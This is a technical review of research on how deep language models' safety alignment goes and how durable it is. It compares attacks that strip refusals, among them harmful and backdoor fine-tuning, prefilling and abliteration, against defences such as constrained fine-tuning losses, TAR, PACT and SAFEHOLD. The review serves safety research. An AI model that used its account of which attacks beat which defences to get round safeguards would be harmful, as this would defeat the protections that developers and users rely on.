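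| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| Samsum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without warmup, the recovery-trained model did better in every row. The gain was large on benign data (23.4% against 2.1% for Samsum), moderate for harmful examples and identity shifting, and small for the backdoor. Qi and colleagues wrote that the model had "better durability against fine-tuning" in the 2024 preprint, but changed this to "slightly better" in the published version.

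The warmup columns weaken the benign fine-tuning result. Ten warmup updates at lower learning rates, without any deepening, brought the original model down to 3.8% on Samsum and 3.3% on SQL. Recovery training did about as well on Samsum and marginally worse on SQL. Warmup did not reduce task performance. The Samsum score was 51.9 with it and 51.7 without, and the SQL score was 99.1 both times. Most of the benign damage in the original comparison came from starting at the full learning rate, which someone fine-tuning in good faith can easily avoid.

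When both models had warmup, recovery training still lowered the rate from 3.8% to 0.6% on Samsum and from 3.3% to 1.5% on SQL. On 330 requests, that is a difference of roughly ten responses on Samsum and six on SQL. The remaining advantage may be real, but it is small, and the paper gives no uncertainties for the recovery-trained model.

Warmup may also protect less in other settings. Guo and colleagues tested two other ways of making fine-tuning gentler. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and ASAM is an optimiser that steers training towards regions where the loss is flat. Both softened the early collapse of refusal but protected less as the amount of fine-tuning grew.

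The result for harmful examples is stronger evidence that depth helps, because warmup had no effect there. Recovery training cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 55.2%. But additional safety training could also have contributed, since the recovery-trained model had received 160 more updates and half of its safety examples were ordinary refusals. Qi and colleagues didn't fine-tune a copy with the same extra training but no harmful openings, which would show how much of the gain comes from depth. They did train versions with harmful openings of up to 5, 25, 50 and 100 tokens, and the success rate of a 40-token prefill attack on these versions ranged from 4.5% to 41.8%. But they tested those versions only on prefilling. Fine-tuning them on the 100 harmful examples would have shown whether deeper alignment is more durable.

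### What happens to the ability to recover

These rates are for plain requests with nothing prefilled, so they don't directly measure whether the model can still recover from a harmful opening. For the harmful attacks, though, they give a lower bound on how often it fails to. The rate on plain requests is roughly $q \times h$ and $q$ can't exceed 1, so $h$ must be at least as large as the rate. Before fine-tuning, the recovery-trained model gave harmful responses to 2.8% to 4.5% of requests with a harmful opening. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, $h$ was at least 55%, so the model had lost most of its ability to recover.

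This is expected from the training data. Fine-tuning on a complete harmful answer trains the model to continue $h_{\le k}$ with the next harmful token for every $k$, which is the behaviour that recovery examples suppress. The recovery-trained model assigns low probability to late harmful tokens as well as early ones, so the loss and the gradient should be large at many positions instead of a few. Deeper alignment gives harmful fine-tuning more to undo, but it also produces a stronger training signal for undoing it.

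The identity-shifting result is more surprising because the training examples contain no harmful answers. They shouldn't teach the model to continue one, so I would expect low $h$ to protect well. Yet the rate was 53.9%, so $h$ had again risen above half. Training a model to be agreeable seems to be enough to weaken its tendency to break off harmful answers.

After fine-tuning on benign data, a low rate of harmful responses to plain requests can hide the same loss, because a model with small $q$ looks safe whatever has happened to $h$. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested $h$ directly by fine-tuning a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B-it on Alpaca and then prefilling 100 harmful tokens. The refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% after 50 updates. The training used LoRA with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, half of what Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2, so it wasn't especially aggressive.

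Alpaca is also the dataset that did no damage to plain refusals in *Safety Offset Learning*. The two experiments used different models and different amounts of data, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a customer could fine-tune a deeply aligned model on harmless instructions and be left with a shallowly aligned one that still passes an ordinary safety test. Most of the claims about depth rest on Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model. A prefilling test on that model after benign fine-tuning would settle whether this happens to it, but nobody has reported one.

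In the same experiments, a classifier that reads the model's hidden states still detected harmful text after both benign and harmful fine-tuning, so the internal signs of harm lasted longer than the refusals. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a few safety examples can restore refusal.

### Attackers who tune their attack or train for longer

The attack with 100 harmful examples follows a fixed recipe of at most about 50 updates, but an attacker who has the weights can do more. Three studies from 2026 tested attacks that put in more effort, against defences other than recovery training.

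In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, using nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different training settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This limit excluded models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates each response from 0 to 1 for how fully and usefully it answers a harmful request.

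Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The strongest attack in 14 of the 21 cases was harmful fine-tuning that also trains the model to respond to a jailbreak-style prompt. Benign fine-tuning raised scores too, though by less. In smaller trials, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, so its larger size did not protect it.

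A base model's divergence from itself is zero at every position, so comparing base and aligned models after harmful fine-tuning helps show whether the changes made by alignment hinder it. If they did, the aligned models should end up clearly safer. Qwen3-4B had a worst-case score of 0.85, against 0.89 for its base model. In the Llama 3 family, the aligned versions scored slightly higher than the base ones, mainly because they wrote better answers. Alignment therefore made little difference after harmful fine-tuning, whichever positions it had changed.

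Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. One of these defences, circuit breakers, disrupts the model's internal states once it starts to produce harmful text. Qi and colleagues describe it as sharing a basic idea with recovery training. A later variant called CRL scored 0.26 after benign fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but both averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks. This is the closest *TamperBench* comes to testing deep alignment. As in Qi and colleagues' results, the defence helped somewhat against accidental damage but little against deliberate attack.

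Small training budgets explain some of the optimism in earlier papers. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weakened attack with at most 64 updates and 2% harmful data. After they tuned the Booster defence against this attack, it lowered the attack's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, the score was still at least 0.82 for every version of the defences they tuned in this way.

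Chua and colleagues found something similar when they attacked their own method, which links a model's internal sign of harm to refusal and had worked well against jailbreak prompts. After fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples, the defended Llama-3.1-8B behaved like the undefended model, so the method did no better than ordinary safety training. Circuit breakers lasted until about 400 examples. Chua and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the network each method alters. Theirs changes a narrow set of directions, which keeps the model useful but leaves the attacker less to reverse.

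Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, changed only the length of the attack. They surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning, some meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour and others meant to let it learn but make its general abilities collapse. Each defence is designed for a limited kind of attack, such as a small shift in the weights or a short simulated attack, and nothing maintains its protection after release.

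They then tested six of the defences on four models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes (3,375 updates), with separate runs at three learning rates. They measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points in each run. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

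The one combination that stayed safe was Zephyr-7B with a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. However, that model had started with much lower ability than the undefended one (0.425 against 0.664 on a mixture of benchmarks). Each run used a single random seed, and three passes is a limited budget, as Zloczower and colleagues point out.

Their attack showed the model 27,000 training examples, counting repeats, while Qi and colleagues' attack showed it 2,500 by repeating 100 examples. The 55.2% for the recovery-trained model was therefore measured early in fine-tuning, and the rate after further training is unknown. Judging by these six defences, it would probably move towards the undefended model's rate.

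### Testing fine-tuning defences with prefilling

The evidence so far concerns models that resist prefilling but give way to fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) looked for the reverse. They tested two defences against fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM, with prefilling and abliteration, which removes refusal by editing the weights directly. TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and trains the model to prefer refusals even after those steps. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and ordinary data oppose each other, so that learning one damages the other.

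The table shows the attack success rate on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, without and with a prefill. The prefill was always the same short, generic compliant opening.

| Llama model | Original | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 15 → 30 | 5 → 14 | 4 → 3 |
| 3 billion parameters | 16 → 37 | 3 → 20 | 6 → 3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 13 → 20 | 2 → 6 | 5 → 9 |

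With SEAM, prefilling added almost as many points as it did on the original models, so whatever SEAM does to gradients, it gives the model little ability to recover. With TAR, prefilling didn't help the attacker at all on the two smaller models and added only four points on the largest.

The paper's headline range of 16% to 96% comes mostly from abliteration, which raised the rate on the 8-billion-parameter model with SEAM from 2% to 73%. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of 96 variants of the edit succeeded. They describe the effect of prefilling alone as modest, but their test was weak. The same opening raised the rate on the undefended 8-billion-parameter model by only seven points, and Struppek and colleagues' survey found that varied prefills work on nearly every model.

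The defences also didn't stop fine-tuning, which further weakens this evidence. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful fine-tuning succeeded 76.6% of the time on the original model, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. SEAM barely resisted fine-tuning or abliteration there, and TAR resisted both somewhat. TAR's resistance to abliteration also varied a lot between the paper's experiments, with the attack succeeding 26% of the time in one and 83% in another on the same benchmark and model.

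The paper's clearest example of a defense affecting abliteration and fine-tuning differently is a method that Kuo and colleagues propose, which simulates abliteration during training. It cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but left that of fine-tuning at 76.8%. In the same experiment, TAR had a larger effect on fine-tuning than on abliteration.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* supports the broader point. It tested three open models, including one with a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model and one that received safety training during pretraining. Combining a malicious system prompt with prefilling substantially raised their harmful response rates, as did removing refusal from their internal representations. Because the first attack combines two techniques, its results don't show how much prefilling contributed.

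### Can one measure cover both?

A model can resist prefilling without resisting fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues' model gave harmful responses 2.8% of the time after a five-token prefill and 55.2% of the time after brief harmful fine-tuning. There is less evidence for the reverse, since no published model firmly resists fine-tuning and keeps its abilities but fails under prefilling. VAA on Zephyr might be a partial candidate, but Zloczower and colleagues didn't test it with prefills.

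There is, however, a reason to expect a separation both ways. Per-token divergence depends only on what the two models output. How a model responds to training also depends on how its weights produce those outputs, and different weights can produce the same ones. Take a model with two weights that computes $f(x) = abx$. With $a = b = 1$ or with $a = 100$ and $b = 0.01$, it gives the same output for every input. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on a loss $L$ changes the product by about

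$$\Delta(ab) \approx -\eta\,(a^2+b^2)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial (ab)}$$

The factor $a^2+b^2$ is 2 in the first case and about 10,000 in the second, so the second model moves 5,000 times as far on the same data. Two language models could likewise have identical divergence curves and very different responses to fine-tuning. (An attacker who noticed the trick could rescale the weights, so it wouldn't make a good defence.)

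A divergence curve therefore can't determine how durable a model's safety is, although it might still correlate with durability among models trained in similar ways. Nobody has published divergence curves for a set of defended models alongside their resistance to fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues measure durability directly by plotting harmfulness and ability against the amount of training, but this requires running the attack that a divergence curve was supposed to make unnecessary. Qi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that safety depth may have several dimensions, including whether safety persists after further training.

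Deep alignment may still be durable if developers build it in early enough. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) puts regular safety reflections into pretraining instead of leaving them all to later training. After benign fine-tuning, the resulting model complied with almost no harmful requests. Its compliance rate also stayed low after harmful fine-tuning, while the rates of two comparison models rose above 75%. But the researchers mixed a little safety data, such as 30 examples, into every fine-tuning set, and they changed their own model's chat template between training and use. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can take both steps, but an attacker with downloaded weights would skip them.

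## Does protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning preserve safety?

Recovery training tries to extend a model's safety further into the response. Qi and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, leaving the alignment shallow and stopping fine-tuning from changing the first few tokens. If safety on plain requests depends on those tokens, the model should stay safe even when training changes the rest of its answers almost freely. The experiment tests both the idea of shallow alignment and a possible defence.

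### The constrained objective

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ at every position. Constrained fine-tuning minimises

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

averaged over the training examples. Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$.

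Let $\Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is negative once fine-tuning has made the token more probable. Since $-\log\sigma(-z) = \log(1+e^z)$, a function called the softplus and written $S(z)$, the loss at one position is

$$\frac{2}{\beta_t}\,S(\beta_t \Delta_t)$$

When $\beta_t$ is small, $S(\beta_t\Delta_t)$ is close to $\log 2 + \beta_t\Delta_t/2$, so the loss is close to $\Delta_t$ plus a constant. Training can change only the $-\log\pi_\theta$ term in $\Delta_t$, so this is ordinary fine-tuning.

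When $\beta_t$ is large, the loss approaches $2\max(\Delta_t, 0)$. This is zero if the token is at least as probable as it was under the aligned model, so raising its probability further doesn't reduce the loss. Qi and colleagues prove that if every possible next token can occur in the data after a given text, the loss reaches zero only when the two models' distributions match, because no token's probability can fall and the probabilities must add up to 1. Real data usually contain only one next token for each text, and then the loss can also be zero when that token has become more probable. A large $\beta_t$ therefore removes most of the incentive to change the distribution but doesn't prevent it from changing.

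The gradient shows how this works during training. At each position it is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t) = \frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}}, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

At the start $r_t = 1$, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If fine-tuning then raises a token's log-probability by 1 nat, making it about 2.7 times as probable, the weight falls to about 0.24 with $\beta_t = 2$ but only to about 0.95 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. For a harmful first token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the weight would be 0.0008 with $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.81 with $\beta_t = 0.1$.

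The weight $w_t$ always stays positive, so the loss slows the rise in a token's log-probability without reversing it. If the log-probability rises at a rate proportional to $w_t$, ten times as much training eventually adds roughly another $2.3/\beta_t$ nats, or about 1.2 nats with $\beta_t = 2$ and 4.6 with $\beta_t = 0.5$. A long enough attack should therefore weaken the protection.

Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from reinforcement learning. They assume that each token in the customer's data is better than what the aligned model would have written, and they subtract from the reward $\beta_t$ times the KL divergence from the aligned model at that position. On this reading, $\beta_t$ is the price of each nat of divergence. They reach the final loss by dropping a KL term that can't be negative, which makes it a bound on the quantity they set out to optimise. (The paper writes this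 term with the two models in the wrong order, but it can't be negative either way.)

### Results on Llama 2 and Gemma

In the main experiments, $\beta_t$ was 0.5 at the first token, 2 at tokens 2 to 5 and 0.1 afterwards. Constraining the first token less than the next four probably helps the model learn the task, since a summary or a database query has to begin differently from a chatbot's reply. These runs used the ten-update warmup described earlier. The table gives percentage attack success rates on HEx-PHI for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma's instruction-tuned 7B model.

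| Fine-tuning data | Llama, ordinary | Llama, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Samsum | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The constrained loss prevented most of the damage from all three attacks. On harmful examples, Gemma ended up about as safe as it had been before fine-tuning (1.8%).

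The benign rows are less impressive because the ordinary runs had no warmup. With warmup, the constrained loss improved on ordinary fine-tuning of Llama by at most three responses out of 330. Ordinary fine-tuning on benign data did little harm to Gemma.

The next table shows how well the models learned the tasks. For Samsum and SQL the score is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and for GSM8K it is accuracy.

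| Model | Task | Before | Ordinary | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Samsum | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama | SQL | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Gemma | Samsum | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma | SQL | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Gemma | GSM8K | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

The constraint cost almost nothing except on GSM8K with Llama, where it removed about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning.

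### Which parts of the recipe matter

Qi and colleagues also tested the loss with the same $\beta$ at every position, and with their original settings but no warmup. The first three numeric columns show attack success rates on Llama, and the last shows accuracy on GSM8K after fine-tuning on that dataset.

| Loss | Harmful examples | Identity shifting | Backdoor, with trigger | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
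| Ordinary, with warmup | 89.4 | 44.8 | 80.5 | 41.6 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ everywhere | 86.2 | 41.6 | 74.4 | 39.4 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ everywhere | 7.2 | 17.1 | 24.3 | 34.8 |
| $\beta = 2$ everywhere | 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Strong on the first five tokens | 4.6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 37.4 |
| Strong on the first five tokens, no warmup | 29.1 | 69.6 | 9.7 | 37.2 |

The run with $\beta = 0.1$ at every position differs from the main configuration only in the first five positions, yet its ASR on harmful examples was 86.2%, compared with 4.6% for the main configuration. This is the paper's best evidence that changes at those positions make a fine-tuned model comply with plain requests.

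A strong constraint on every token kept the model safe but left GSM8K accuracy at 2.1%, far below the model's 25.5% before fine-tuning. The middle setting of 0.5 on every token did reasonably well, so concentrating the constraint on the first tokens improves the trade-off between safety and task performance but isn't the only way to preserve safety. A run with a strong constraint on late tokens and a weak one on early tokens would show whether constraining the first five positions is necessary as well as sufficient.

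Without warmup, the constrained loss left an ASR of 29.1% on harmful examples and 69.6% on identity shifting. On Samsum it gave essentially no protection (23.1%, against 23.4% for ordinary fine-tuning). This is because the weight starts at 1, so the first few updates, which do most of the damage, are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Warmup keeps those updates small until the constraint takes effect.

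These ASRs again come from requests without a prefill. The constraint after the fifth token is so weak that the model should learn to continue harmful answers almost as readily as under ordinary fine-tuning. The loss keeps $q$ low but lets $h$ rise. We expect a prefill of more than five harmful tokens to elicit harmful answers effectively from these models, but Qi and colleagues don't report that test.

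Recovery training aims to keep $h$ low, which suggests combining it with the constrained loss. Qi and colleagues did this, with warmup, and found no consistent gain. Compared with the constrained loss on the original model, the combination lowered the rate for identity shifting from 8.1% to 3.0% and for Samsum from 3.2% to 1.2%. But it did slightly worse on harmful examples (5.2% against 4.6%) and on the backdoor (12.7% against 10.9%).

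The defence works only where the provider runs the training, because anyone who downloads the weights can use the ordinary loss. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can impose the constraint with little extra computation. It needs only the aligned model's probability for each training token, which it can compute in one pass over the data before training. Even then, the company needs other safeguards, because Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) showed in *No, of Course I Can!* that attackers can bypass defences confined to the early tokens.

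### How the loss performs in other groups' tests

Two later papers compared their own methods with this loss, and in both it did much worse than in the original experiments. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) calls it "Deep Token". The paper's own method uses a guardrail model, a classifier trained to spot harmful text, to judge whether a response is safe so far, and that judgment sets how strongly to constrain training on each stretch. The model being fine-tuned learns as usual from text that looks safe, but where the text looks harmful, a KL penalty instead holds the model near its original distribution.

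After ordinary fine-tuning on PureBad, a set of harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' 2023 work, GPT-4o judged 4.9% of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's responses to HEx-PHI safe. The share was 35.8% with the constrained loss and 72.1% with the guardrail method. Simply using a guardrail to remove harmful examples before training gave 56.4%.

A second test used GSM8K problems mixed with harmful and safe examples in a ratio of 9:1:1. The constrained loss reached only 8.0% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 35.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 35.1% for the guardrail method. It was also less safe than ordinary fine-tuning, with 44.6% safe responses on HEx-PHI against 73.9%. These results come from a model with only 1 billion parameters, using each method's originally published hyperparameters. The values of $\beta$ that suited Llama 2 may not suit a much smaller model, but a provider would have the same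 problem with every new model it released.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tested a wider range of models. Their method, PACT, constrains particular tokens wherever they appear in a response, while Qi and colleagues' loss constrains the tokens at particular positions. To choose the tokens, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions, computed how much more probable each token was under that model than under its base model, and kept the 50 with the largest average difference. The list includes "I", "cannot" and "Such", but also the comma.

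Four models were fine-tuned on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. The table shows the results when the task was GSM8K. Attack success rate (ASR) is measured on HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Model | ASR, ordinary | ASR, constrained loss | ASR, PACT | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained loss | Accuracy, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 81.7 | 56.0 | 80.9 |
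| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0 | 34.5 | 4.0 | 46.4 | 43.7 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0 | 42.5 | 14.5 | 75.7 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

The constrained loss always reduced the ASR, but the ASR stayed far above the 4.6% and 1.9% that Qi and colleagues measured on harmful examples. With this loss, Qwen learned almost nothing about the task (its accuracy before training was 56.6%) and still answered most harmful requests.

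One likely reason is the length of the training. Wang and colleagues made 7,500 updates (three passes through 5,000 examples in batches of two), while the original paper's attack with 100 harmful examples took about 50. Since the constraint only slows the rise in the probability of harmful tokens, it should hold less well over a longer run. The other differences, such as the judge and the use of LoRA, may also matter. Both papers promoted a rival method, so the researchers had little reason to get the best results from the older one.

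### What the later methods change

PACT keeps the ordinary loss and adds a KL penalty with a weight of 3, computed at every position in the answer but only over the 50 chosen tokens. A shallowly aligned model predicts more of a harmful answer once it has seen the start of one, so keeping the fine-tuned model close to that prediction would protect very little. Wang and colleagues therefore use a reference that also mixes in the aligned model's prediction when it sees only the response so far and not the request.

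Their ablation suggests that this change of reference matters more than the choice of tokens. On a news classification task with 10% harmful data, the ASR on HarmBench was 73.0% when the KL penalty covered the whole vocabulary. Restricting it to the 50 tokens gave 69.0%, and weighting those tokens by importance gave 51.5%. Adding the new reference lowered the ASR to 10.5%. Qi and colleagues' loss gave 45.5% in the same setting, so concentrating on early positions worked better than a uniform penalty on every token. However, the strengths of the two penalties aren't directly comparable.

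PACT still depends on token position, since the new reference has full weight only for the first $N$ tokens, after which its weight fades. Safety was about the same for any $N$ between 8 and 128, so the first few tokens evidently account for most of the safety benefit here too.

In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) take "I", "cannot" and "can't" from the stock refusals of aligned models and penalise the squared difference between each word's logit in the fine-tuned model and in the original. On PureBad, this penalty kept Llama-2-7B-Chat at 0% harmful responses, compared with 62.3% after ordinary LoRA training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate was 4.0% to 13.5%, depending on the words chosen, compared with 47.3% after ordinary LoRA training and 12.7% before fine-tuning.

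It is a little surprising that this works. The probability of "I" depends on all the logits, so keeping its own logit fixed doesn't stop "Sure" from becoming more likely. Bach and Tran concede that constraining tokens may not be enough for comprehensive safety. They also use a stronger penalty for high-risk datasets than for benign ones, and a provider wouldn't always know which kind a customer had uploaded. They don't compare their method with Qi and colleagues' loss.

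All of these methods apply the constraint to the customer's own examples. If those are summaries or school mathematics, the constraint acts on how the model begins a summary or a solution, and protects its refusals only indirectly, through shared weights. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFEHOLD, which applies the constraint to harmful requests instead. The provider keeps eight such requests and records the aligned model's next-token distribution at the start of its response to each. Every training update then includes a KL penalty for moving away from those distributions, along with ordinary supervised training on a complete refusal.

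They added the second part because a strong initial refusal signal did not reliably prevent harmful output. After fine-tuning a Qwen coding model on harmful code, they grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal. Of the 32 requests where this probability was above 0.9, 22 still led to harmful content. Evidently, the first token of a refusal predicts a safe response much less reliably after harmful fine-tuning than in an untouched chat model. Qi and colleagues constrain the first five tokens, which should help, but their ablation doesn't vary that number.

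Across five models and three benchmarks of harmful coding requests, SAFEHOLD reduced the average ASR after 600 updates on purely harmful data from 95.1% to 23.1%. The models fully refused only 2.7% of harmless requests in XSTest. Tian and colleagues count any response scoring 3 or more out of 5 as a successful attack, a stricter test of the model than Qi and colleagues' cutoff of 5, and they didn't test the constrained loss. The two halves of SAFEHOLD together gave a lower ASR than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Holding the first position still, even on the right requests, therefore failed to protect some safety, which training on the rest of the refusal could recover.

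## Where does the divergence lie in models that reason before answering?

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, often for hundreds of tokens, before it answers. Qi and colleagues counted token positions from the start of the response, which in Llama 2 and Gemma is also the start of the answer. In a reasoning model the two positions differ, and safety training can act at either one or anywhere in between.

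Write $c$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer, $P$ for the safety-trained model and $Q$ for the model it is compared with. The chain rule splits the total divergence between them into a reasoning term and an answer term:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(c,a \mid x)\,\|\,Q(c,a \mid x)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(c \mid x)\,\|\,Q(c \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(a \mid x,c)\,\|\,Q(a \mid x,c)\big)\Big]$$

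If the reasoning determines whether the model refuses, nearly all the divergence from the base model can occur in the reasoning tokens. The divergence over the answer tokens can then be close to zero, because the base model would also refuse when given reasoning that ends in a decision to refuse. A divergence curve over the answer alone would look flat even for a model that refuses reliably.

### Where the decision falls

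In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested how much a model's reasoning affects whether it complies with a request. They gave four open models 2,446 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline, and sampled five reasoning texts per request and five answers per reasoning text. A judge model that saw only the answers scored them from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table compares how much the scores varied across all 25 answers to a request with how much they varied among answers that shared the same reasoning.

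| Model | Standard deviation, same request | Standard deviation, same request and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this fall would occur even if the reasoning had no influence on the answers. Suppose one answer in 25 complies fully and the other 24 refuse. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.196, but the average standard deviation within the five groups is 0.08. This effect could explain a good part of the halving in the DeepSeek models, but not the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

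The evidence is clearer for individual requests. For one request, the DeepSeek Llama model wrote five reasoning texts. It complied in all ten answers that followed each of two texts, and refused in all ten that followed each of the other three.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for where in the reasoning the outcome is settled, using 32 such requests for each of two models. They cut each reasoning text after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the outcome often stopped varying after a single sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it settled gradually over the whole reasoning text.

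The wording of the first sentence could strongly affect the DeepSeek model's compliance. For one request about fraud, an opening in which the model set out to solve the problem itself led to an average compliance score of 0.98 over 15 continuations, while an opening that described someone else asking for the same thing led to 0.00. The same two openings produced scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the DeepSeek Qwen model, which also learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

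This looks like shallow alignment moved to the start of the reasoning. The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B may come from training, since OpenAI taught that model to reason about safety policies, while DeepSeek documents no safety training for its distilled models. But Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the models also differ in size. They also chose requests whose outcome varied with the reasoning, so the experiment can't show where the decision happens for requests that a model always refuses. The model might decide to refuse those before it writes anything, or it might reach the same refusal by reasoning every time.

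Some models also refuse without any sign of the decision in their reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several safety-trained models in *SAVeR2* on Beyond Safe Answer, a benchmark that scores the reasoning and the answer separately. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, trained by reinforcement learning with a single reward for safe responses, gave safe answers 98% of the time, but its reasoning handled the risk properly only 12% of the time. Searching that model's reasoning for the moment of refusal would have turned up little.

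### New reasoning text and old comparison models

The per-token divergence between a reasoning model and a pretrained base model would be high whatever the safety training had done. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.001 to the marker that opens the reasoning, and the trained model always writes it. That token alone contributes about 6.9 nats, even on harmless requests, which is more than twice what the refusal contributed in the earlier worked example. The reasoning that follows is also phrased differently from the base model's text. At 0.3 nats per token, 500 tokens of reasoning would add 150 nats.

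The three studies that have measured divergence in this setting all avoid a pretrained base model. They differ in almost everything else.

| Study | Models compared | Text along which they are compared | Where divergence is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Chat model told to assess and decide before replying, with and without reinforcement learning | Original chat model's reply | Near the position of the decision, then fading |
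| Ma and colleagues | Either of those models and the original chat model | Original chat model's reply | From the first token onwards |
| Sun and colleagues | Reasoning model before and after safety training | Safety data and general data | Throughout on safety data, low on general data |
| Fu and colleagues | Reasoning model with and without a safety instruction | Uninstructed model's responses | First ten tokens, and words that open a compliant answer |

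Ma and colleagues measured divergence along text that contains neither the assessment nor the decision. The text is the reply that the original chat model wrote without the instruction, so it starts answering at once. They found where the decision falls in the models' own outputs and marked that position on the curve for this other text. The peak near the mark may therefore not show that training changed the assessment and the decision, although it seems to. At position 30, for example, the curve compares what the two models would write next after 29 tokens of a reply that skipped the assessment. Neither model would normally write such a reply.

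They also turned off Qwen3-8B's built-in reasoning for the measurement, although they had trained the model with it on. Measuring the curve over the trained model's full output, including its reasoning and decision line, would test their interpretation much better. The existing curve still shows that training changed predictions well beyond the first token.

The divergence from the original chat model comes largely from the instruction to begin with a line about the user's intent instead of the reply.

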